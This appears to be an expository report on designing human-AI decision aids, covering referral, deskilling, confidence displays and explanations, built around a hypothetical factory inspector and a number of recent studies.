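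For drivers, the threshold also affects timing, because a system that waits for stronger evidence warns later. Song and Wolfe played dashcam clips to 46 young drivers, who had to indicate as quickly as possible which side of the road a hazard was on. When a beep sounded half a second before the hazard began, they responded an average of 77 milliseconds after it began. When the beep sounded just as the hazard began, they took 289 milliseconds. Accuracy was about three percentage points lower with the early beep than with no beeps. Every clip contained a hazard, so the study measured the benefit of early warnings without the false alarms they bring on a real road.

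People who judge an aid may weigh its errors differently from people who work with it. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants' ratings of an AI's mistakes depended strongly on how dangerous the situation was. The researchers therefore expected false alarms to get milder ratings than misses. If managers and regulators share that attitude, they will lower thresholds, and operators will have to deal with the extra alarms. A designer comparing aids should have users try them and record compliance and reliance separately, because a trial that counts only misses will favour the aid that users may be least able to work with.

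### When the aid far exceeds the user

Once the factory has chosen the matched strong aid, it has to decide whether the inspector should still press the button. Compared with the lamp alone, an ideal inspector would add 7 points per 1,000 items, but real ones would probably lose 80 or more. Douer and Meyer expect designers and regulators to have to choose, case by case, between automating the decision and keeping the person at some loss of performance. They also suggest giving the person additional, more meaningful duties, but they do not recommend any one option.

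The case for automating goes beyond the 80 points. Seven points per 1,000 items is unlikely to cover an inspector's wages, and automating would keep an inspector from being held responsible for the lamp's mistakes. The Israeli dairy is a clearer example. Its sensors almost always determine the operator's best action, so the dairy would lose almost nothing by connecting them directly to the flushing system. The exception is a tank that someone has only just filled, which a record of filling times could handle. In one scenario that Douer and colleagues put to the dairy's staff, a false alert came half an hour after the shift manager had filled the tank, and a timer could have accounted for the filling even though the manager was out of the control room.

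One reason to keep the inspector is that the lamp may become less accurate after the factory tests it. Inspectors who take too large a share give some protection against this. With cutoffs of −1 and +1, they score 48 points fewer per 1,000 items than the lamp alone while its d′ is 2.3. They roughly break even if its d′ falls to 1.8, and they score 290 points more if the lamp starts turning red and green at random. But the lamp would have to be random about one seventh of the time for the gains to offset the losses, and a factory should repair a lamp that unreliable.

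Other reasons for keeping a person have nothing to do with accuracy. A rejected loan applicant may want someone who can listen to an objection, explain the decision and answer for it. Some people hold that a machine should never decide whom to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. This objection stands even if Douer and Meyer are right that future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling combatants from non-combatants. The law may also require a person to take part. An organisation can reasonably accept a lower score for these reasons, and the comparison lets it estimate the loss. In the factory, the loss is about 80 points per 1,000 items with inspectors like Douer and Meyer's participants.

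An organization that pays people to review an aid's recommendations should check that they actually review them. A loan applicant gains nothing from an employee who approves each recommendation in four seconds. An employee who handled only appeals, with time to read the file and authority to change the result, would serve the applicant better. Reviewing only appeals doesn't work for weapons, because people who object to automated weapons want a human to make each decision to kill. A designer who accepts that demand has to give the operator independent information and enough time to use it, even if the weapon fires more slowly.

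In the factory, the most promising option is to give the inspector a different task, because checking the lamp can protect far more points than overruling it. If the lamp's d′ slipped unnoticed from 2.3 to 1.8, the factory would lose about 142 points per 1,000 items. An ideal inspector at the button would recover 19 of those points, or 26 if they knew about the fault. An inspector who instead dismantled a random sample of about 220 items and compared their true condition with the lamp's signals would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, after which an engineer could restore all 142 points.

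## Dividing the work so that the user can add something

Changing how work is divided between an inspector and a machine can make the inspector far more useful to the factory, even if neither gets better at the task. For example, the inspector might check the lamp instead of overruling the machine. Designers can divide work by stage, with the aid doing some steps of every decision and the user doing the others, or by case, with the aid deciding clear cases and referring the rest. They can also divide the information, so that the user sees something the aid does not.

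### Dividing by stage

Every decision involves gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Suppose the factory moves its inspector to an office, where a screen shows the classifier's measurement of each item. The inspector now does everything except gather the information. But if the inspector applies a fixed cutoff, the general ResQu formula gives a responsibility score of 0, because the measurement determines every decision. Douer and Meyer similarly concluded that people who perform major functions in weapon systems often have low comparative responsibility.

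An inspector can have real skill despite that zero. If the classifier's own threshold were 0.03, a lamp wired to the reject chute would earn 220 points per 1,000 items, while an inspector who read the same measurements and applied the right cutoff would earn 700. A designer who gives users only the later stages should therefore measure their contribution by the payoff, and ask whether an engineer could achieve the same payoff by changing a setting.

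Splitting a task by stage can work well when the aid searches and the user judges. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for a court judgment against a defendant who had not responded. Users with an assistant that supplied citations were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided users. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a longer chain, in which an optimisation algorithm recommended an order, a language model revised it and a person made the final choice. Averaged over three versions of the task, the full chain scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of two shorter chains, one without the person and one without the language model.

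A finer division splits each question into subtasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini answer the subtasks it was confident about, pass the others to a person and assemble the results. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points in a fact-finding test and 25 in a test on long texts. It made no difference in three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Each result comes from a few dozen questions at most.

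Users may also have little to do even when the design assigns them part of the work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with Google's Gemini in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model filled in answers to 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left none blank. Participants who were supposed to share the analysis mostly reviewed the model's answers.

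### Dividing by case

A designer can instead give each case to the aid or the user, depending on which handles that kind of case better. In an invented example, an aid is right on 97 per cent of 800 clear cases but only 60 per cent of 200 unclear ones, while a user is right on 80 per cent of the unclear ones.

| | Correct if the aid decides everything | Correct if the aid refers unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
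| 800 clear cases | 776 | 776 |
| 200 unclear cases | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 896 | 936 |

Referral adds 40 correct decisions, even if the user is much worse than the aid at clear cases, because the user never decides those.

The user's share is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about a decision that remains after the aid outputs "yes", "no" or "refer". If decisions are evenly split between yes and no among both referred cases and other cases, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. None remains after a "yes" or a "no", but the full 1 bit remains after a "refer" if the user decides those cases without the aid's help. The aid refers a fifth of cases, so the user's overall share is 20 per cent, an average of 100 per cent on referred cases and 0 per cent on the others. An organisation should report the two groups separately, because the average doesn't describe either group.

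The user halves the errors on the cases the aid refers, making 40 where the aid would have made 80. Error counts can still reflect unfairly on the user, who makes 40 of the 64 remaining errors and has an error rate of 20 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the aid.

Showing the user the aid's guess about a referred case makes little difference. If the user weighs the guess perfectly and the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the user's accuracy rises from 80 to about 80.7 per cent, and the user's share of responsibility for the referred cases falls to about 95 per cent.

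*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found the same pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. The experiment measured how often people classified a statement correctly at each level of confidence that the AI (GPT-4o) expressed. A statement should go to a person only when people are more accurate than the AI at that confidence level. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment did worse than the AI alone because they gave their own information too much weight.

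Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies. Their registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under each policy. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and referred the uncertain ones to participants along with the AI's assessment. It did not perform significantly better than a policy that referred them without the assessment. For all five policies, the accuracy predicted from the first stage was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

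Referral becomes less valuable as aids improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would refer far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They based this estimate on people's earlier behaviour, not on a new experiment.

Referral also depends on how well the aid can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the aid in the invented example referred 200 cases at random and the user got 80 per cent of them right, the total correct would be about 877, which is worse than with no referral. Real aids fall between these extremes. Xu and colleagues collected answers from over 420 people on a varied set of questions, on which the people got 49.9 per cent right and GPT-5-mini got 68.9. Choosing the more confident of the two answers got only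 69.3 per cent right, partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better an AI's confidence separated them, the more often a participant working with it beat both the AI and their own unaided answers.

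### What referral does to the user

Most designs assume that people decide the cases referred to them as well as they would decide the same cases in ordinary work. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, reports its highest accuracy for a policy of giving some cases to the AI and the rest to people, but it calculated that accuracy from answers participants had already given under another condition. Two experiments suggest that the assumption is unreliable.

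In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues studied "learning to defer", in which a system learns from data which cases to refer. Such systems tend to refer rare kinds of case most often. In a set of chest X-rays where 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three systems referred 38 to 48 per cent of the collapsed lungs, with a target of referring a tenth of all cases. The mix of referred cases may therefore differ greatly from what the user expects.

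To measure the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. Participants correctly classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when the images were evenly split, but only 62 per cent when nine images in ten were smooth. Average accuracy over all images was 75 per cent in the balanced group and about 65 per cent in the two lopsided groups. In the invented referral example, a fall of ten points would cancel half of the gain.

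Participants in the group with mostly smooth images seem to have judged the images no less well than those in the balanced group. They classified 86 per cent of the rare non-smooth images correctly, and the rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in both groups. But their threshold moved the wrong way, so they needed more evidence to call an image smooth when smooth images were most common. Pesenti and colleagues think that long runs of the same answer made participants doubt themselves, as happens to students in multiple-choice exams, though they call the evidence for this inconclusive. They suggest warning users that referred cases may be unevenly distributed. In the factory, the inspector would need to know the rate of defects among referred items as well as among all items.

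The second experiment tested selective prediction, in which the aid withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave each of 259 clinicians nine written cases of patients with severe breathing difficulty. Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians saw every estimate. The other half saw, in place of each withheld estimate, a message that the model deferred to them.

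On the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without the AI and 50 per cent when they saw its estimates. Withholding the estimates recovered part of this loss. But clinicians from whom the estimates were withheld failed to treat patients who needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians without an AI did. They seem to have taken a missing estimate as a reason not to treat, although they had confirmed that it could have favoured either decision.

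A real aid would probably do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which estimates to withhold. They withheld every wrong estimate, and only 11 per cent of those they withheld were correct.

The number of referrals matters too. A user with 200 cases can spend five times as long on each as a user with 1,000, but may still tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that models how a person's performance improves with practice and then declines with fatigue. The system sends more cases to the AI as the person tires. Its tests used simulated people.

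### Dividing the information

Two parties who make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. Suppose a user and an aid each have a d′ of 1.5, and the user can see the aid's exact measurement as well as their own. The best policy is to add the two measurements. This doubles the distance between the averages for defective and intact items to 2d′, but it also adds up the errors. If the errors have a correlation of r among items of the same kind, the standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2r). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

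combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

The pair reaches a d′ of 2.12 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.58 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If defective and intact items are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, either party alone would be right about 773 times in 1,000. Together they would be right about 856 times with uncorrelated errors and 785 times with a correlation of 0.8.

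The correlation also determines how much of the decision should come from the user. If the aid shows only a red or green lamp, an ideal user's share falls from about 62 per cent when errors are uncorrelated to about a third when the correlation is 0.8.

A weaker user with separate information can therefore be the better partner. If the inspector's d′ were only 1 but their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the two could reach a combined d′ of √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.80. So a factory whose classifier works from photographs may gain more by letting the inspector pick up and tap each item than by training them to read the same photographs. Douer and Meyer's model allows for this, since only the person or only the machine may be able to observe some features of a case.

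An experiment with professional radiologists supports the idea. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, which counts evidence twice when, for example, the radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow.

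In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems on information that people don't already use. Such an aid might be less accurate on its own but more useful to its user.

### When the pair does worse than one party

Whether a person and an AI succeed together depends on what they are compared with. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with an AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found plenty of augmentation but, on average, no synergy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations in the meta-analysis beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever party was better. When the person was better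 than the AI, the pair beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI.

The factory results fit this pattern, since participants with the strong aid did better than an ideal unaided inspector could but worse than the lamp alone.

More recent experiments show that users do not always add something just because their errors differ from the aid's. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or its statements deceptive. Taking the majority answer of three people for each item, people without help were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent. But people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items, so someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have been right on 78.0 per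 cent.

The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, so a person was a better partner for either model than the other model was. (These correlations are based on whether each answer was right, so they can't be used directly in the formula above.) But no practical method captured much of this advantage. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone.

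People were less useful as a check when they had help beforehand. When Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent, but on items that Sonnet got wrong in its own separate answers, it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. With Gemini's subtasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Xu and colleagues found a better overall result when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

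An organisation that wants its users to catch the aid's errors should therefore measure their accuracy on the cases the aid gets wrong. Overall accuracy can stay level or rise while users get worse at catching those errors.

### Who judges first

If users tend to repeat an aid's errors, having them decide before they see its answer protects their judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied urgent medical decisions in which a recommendation appeared after a delay. In 58 cases, participants had already answered when an incorrect recommendation appeared. They changed their answer in only three of them, twice to a wrong one. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced shoppers most when shown before other users' reviews. Shoppers who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinions after seeing the summary.

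But people who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. They agreed more with the AI's correct ratings than with errors the researchers had planted, so they could often tell the two apart. Yet they revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

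Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders by randomly assigning 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after making their own diagnosis. Blinded graders scored their answers. Doctors who began with the AI scored 85 per cent and those who consulted it second scored 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, which was significant.

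Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75 per cent. That baseline came from the first answers of the AI-second group, so a second look at the case may explain some of that group's improvement. Neither group beat the AI alone (87 per cent in the results section, 90 in the abstract), though again their differences from it were not significant.

Having the user judge first can also make the aid's answer less independent. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it had not done so. A designer can easily prevent this by sending the model the case alone and combining the answers afterwards.

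For a single decision with a strong aid, these results give little reason to require the user to answer first. A better reason is to learn what the user can do unaided, and for that the user needs to answer first only in a sample of cases.

### Loss of skill

The user's proper share of responsibility can also change when the user's sensitivity changes. Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 2.3 works for years beside an aid with the same sensitivity and gradually stops examining items closely. If the inspector's d′ falls to 1, the theoretical share drops from 47 to 12 per cent. The factory loses most on a day when the lamp is broken and the inspector has to work unaided. Even with ideal decisions, the inspector would then earn 260 points per 1,000 items, compared with 700 at the original sensitivity.

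The gap between the measured and theoretical shares would not reveal this decline. An inspector who became less skilled and correctly deferred more to the aid would still match the theoretical share, because that share would have fallen too.

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall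 of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues did not run a randomised trial, so a change in patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

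| Doctors | Before | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's improvement with the aid was statistically significant. After the aid was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish estimate of six. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in some procedures while the researchers measured the others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the aid is removed.

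Their trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones gained practice over about two years, which could have hidden a loss. Their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Doctors also estimated the size of growths by eye.

Neither study measured d′. A detection rate depends on how many patients have growths, how well the doctor can see them and how readily the doctor reports them, so a change in any of the three could explain a fall. A factory can test its inspectors more precisely by switching the lamp off for a random sample of items whose true condition it can establish. With small samples, the factory would need several rounds to tell a real decline from chance.

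## Showing users how good the aid is

An inspector can rely on the lamp the right amount only if they know roughly how good both they and the lamp are. A designer can show inspectors five kinds of information about this.

| Information | Example in the factory | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's overall accuracy | Right on 875 of 1,000 items | The user's general opinion of the aid |
| The reliability of this output | 82 of 100 red-lit items are defective | How strong the user's own evidence must be before they overrule it |
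| The evidence behind this output | The length the classifier measured, and where it placed the edges | Whether the user can spot a mistake on this item |
| Known weak spots | Right on only 55 of 100 shiny items | Which items the user examines closely |
| The user's own record beside the aid's | 38 of the last 96 overrides were right | The user's opinion of their own judgement |

An accuracy figure can correct a mistaken belief about the aid, but it can't help users find individual errors because the figure is the same for every item. But an inspector who sees that the classifier measured from a scratch instead of the item's edge has a reason to overrule the light for that item.

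The ideal weak inspector in the earlier calculations already knows the lamp's error rates and their own, so displaying these can bring a real inspector closer to the limit of 707 points per 1,000 items but can't raise it. Showing the classifier's exact measurement would raise the limit to 748 points, because the inspector could combine it with their own observation for a d′ of √(1² + 2.3²), or about 2.5. Their optimal share would rise from 12 to about 22 per cent, because they could tell a borderline red light from a clear one and overrule more of the borderline ones.

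Knowing where the aid is weak can help almost as much. Suppose 100 items in every 1,000 are shiny and the lamp is right on only 55 of them. An inspector who judged the shiny items without the lamp and copied it on the rest would get 69 of the shiny ones right and gain about 34 points over copying the lamp on every item.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The factory's lamp catches 87.5 per cent of defective items and gives a false alarm on 12.5 per cent of intact ones, so it is right 87.5 per cent of the time however common defects are. What a red light means depends heavily on how common they are. With prevalence p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives

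positive predictive value = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)]

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 items.

| | 40% defective | 2% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp's accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Red lights | 425 | 140 |
| Defective items among them | 350 | 17.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 12.5% |
| Green lights | 575 | 860 |
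| Defective items among them | 50 | 2.5 |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 99.7% |

An inspector who knew only the 87.5 per cent figure would probably reject most red-lit items in both cases. With the usual payoffs, rejecting an item is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being defective. When 2 per cent of items are defective, an inspector who copied the lamp would earn about 750 points, while one who accepted everything would earn 940. At that defect rate, a lamp stuck on green would be 98 per cent accurate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls the same problem in surveillance the "base-rate trap": when targets are rare enough, nearly everyone a system flags is innocent.

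The display should therefore change with the lamp's colour and with the defect rate. At 40 per cent prevalence, it should read "About 82 in 100 items with a red light are defective" after red, and "About 9 in 100 items with a green light are defective" after green. At 2 per cent, the figures should be 1 in 8 after red and 3 in 1,000 after green. The display should also show the 40 per cent break-even point beside these figures, so that the inspector can see that a typical red-lit item is worth rejecting at 40 per cent prevalence but not at 2 per cent. The figures describe items before the inspector has looked at them, so the inspector still has to add their own evidence. At 2 per cent prevalence, they should reject a red-lit item only if its length is at least 4.7 times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one.

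Counts may also be easier to use than percentages. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a study of skin-cancer screening in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as frequencies.

If the aid can grade its alarms, it should show users how often each grade is correct. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), 25 per cent of the weakest alerts on hospital patients were correct, compared with 66 per cent of stronger ones. A single average would make nurses take the weak alerts too seriously and the strong ones too lightly.

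Users rarely work out these figures from experience. In a study reported in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants looked for stalled blood vessels in videos with one of three aids. One aid's errors were mostly missed stalls, another's were mostly false alarms, and the third's were evenly divided. Afterwards, 62 per cent of participants thought their aid's errors were evenly divided, whichever aid they had used. Of the 33 whose aid made mostly one kind of error, only nine correctly said which kind.

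Users' memory of how often an aid was wrong is unreliable too. *Investigating the Perceived Precision and validity of a Field-Deployable Machine Learning-based Tool* (2021) asked 12 users of an app that detects symptoms of post-traumatic stress what percentage of its alerts had been false. Their average estimate was 18.6 per cent, but they had marked 34.7 per cent as false when the alerts arrived.

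### Stated accuracy and confidence

Experiments on all these displays have had mixed results. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of telling users the aid's overall accuracy. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, almost everyone understood an accuracy figure, and it reminded people that the AI makes mistakes. Some said they needed to see it only once, before using the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* told participants that its aid was about 76 per cent accurate, and their own accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent once they saw its answers. But it did not vary the stated figure, so we can't tell how much the figure contributed to the rise.

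More research concerns the aid's confidence in a particular answer. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that showing confidence levels brought people closer to the AI's answer when it was right and made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. People still relied too much on the AI when they were shown visual explanations or charts of its past performance.

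Other results are less encouraging. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts an AI's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself was misleading. With so few experts, the result shows only that the problem occurs.

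*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty in language models' answers. Marking uncertainty on individual word fragments made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Showing the uncertainty of each relation stated in the answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking, which is a serious drawback if an organisation employs people to check the answers.

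Wording alone can also change how much users rely on an aid. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged language led people to accept fewer answers but did not make people's decisions more accurate. It also explains that an earlier confidence display failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence. The inspector faces this problem if dirty items are hard for both the inspector and the classifier to judge. A display can correctly identify those items, but that doesn't give the inspector a better way to judge them.

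A confidence score must also mean what users think it means. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) used a naval game to study advice from two AIs. The confidence score in the game was the log probability of the action an AI had chosen, which describes how strongly the AI favoured that action over its alternatives, not the chance that the action will succeed.

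Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still be informative. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), the overconfident AI's scores are shifted upwards by the same amount for right and wrong answers. A user could make full use of them by accepting answers only at a score of 0.75 instead of 0.5, but would first have to learn how inflated the scores are.

Some researchers adjust the displayed probabilities to suit how people read them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) calibrated a model's confidence, then adjusted it again using prospect theory, which describes how people overweight and underweight probabilities. The second adjustment improved people's decisions, but it could mislead users who have learned to take the numbers literally, and different users may need different adjustments.

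In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants practised with an AI's predictions before a test in which they estimated the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. Only those who saw the AI's original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated, and they became little or no better at telling the cells apart. A display can therefore improve users' calibration without improving their ability to classify cases.

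Confidence displays can also change how confident users are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. An inspector deciding whether to override the lamp has to compare the strength of its evidence with the strength of their own, and this shift in confidence could make that comparison harder.

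### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can help users catch errors if it contains something they can check. But it may also just make the advice more persuasive, so that users follow it more often whether it's right or wrong.

A preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found the second pattern. Its aid combined several kinds of input and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the aid's overall advice. Others also saw the advice based on each input, explanations, or both.

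| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

In 1,000 decisions, the additions would lead people to follow about 72 more pieces of correct advice and overrule 21 fewer pieces of wrong advice. Accuracy improved because most of the advice was right, but people barely got better at telling right advice from wrong. Following all of the advice would have raised their accuracy further, to 75 per cent.

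The experiment measured reliance, but its figures also imply that people contributed less. Their ResQu score fell from about 94 to 82 per cent, assuming that the two possible answers were equally common and that people followed the aid equally often whichever answer it recommended. That is an improvement for users who overrule a good aid too often. With an aid that was right only 40 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

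Expertise only partly protects users from an aid's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and lay participants an AI's judgements on tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, the tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and the lay participants 75.5 per cent. When the AI also gave its reasoning in text, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Both groups did better on the questions the AI got wrong when they saw no AI suggestion.

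According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In the factory, showing where the classifier placed an edge meets this condition, because users can see at a glance whether the spot is wrong. A list of the features that influenced the classifier could take longer to assess than the item itself.

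Specific evidence also seems to help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help and could switch to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent, while the AI's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether people switched. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

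Explanations can also get good ratings without anyone testing whether they expose errors. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 mariners and nautical students an assistant's advice on avoiding collisions, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Most found the output easy to understand, and most disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. The advice was always correct, so the survey could not test whether the scores would help an officer notice when the assistant recommended a bad manoeuvre.

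### Making users stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, such as delaying the advice, requiring users to answer first, or asking them why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In the best-known early experiment with AI advice, forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users found the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome.

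Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most in a workplace.

Even a prompt that works can harm users who already overrule the aid too often, as weak participants did with the strong lamp in the rectangle experiments. Asking them why the lamp might be wrong would probably make them overrule it more. Each extra override on a randomly chosen item lowers the score by 1.8 points on average, so four of them would cancel the 7 points that an ideal inspector adds. A designer should therefore first check the log to see whether users overrule too much or too little. Prompts limited to shiny items, or to measurements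 near the classifier's cutoff, would interrupt inspectors when a second look is most likely to help.

### Feedback on results

Feedback teaches users about the aid and about themselves. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the true answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to match the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. Feedback also helped the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study make better use of a strong aid. But real users often get such feedback late or never, according to the 2026 paper.

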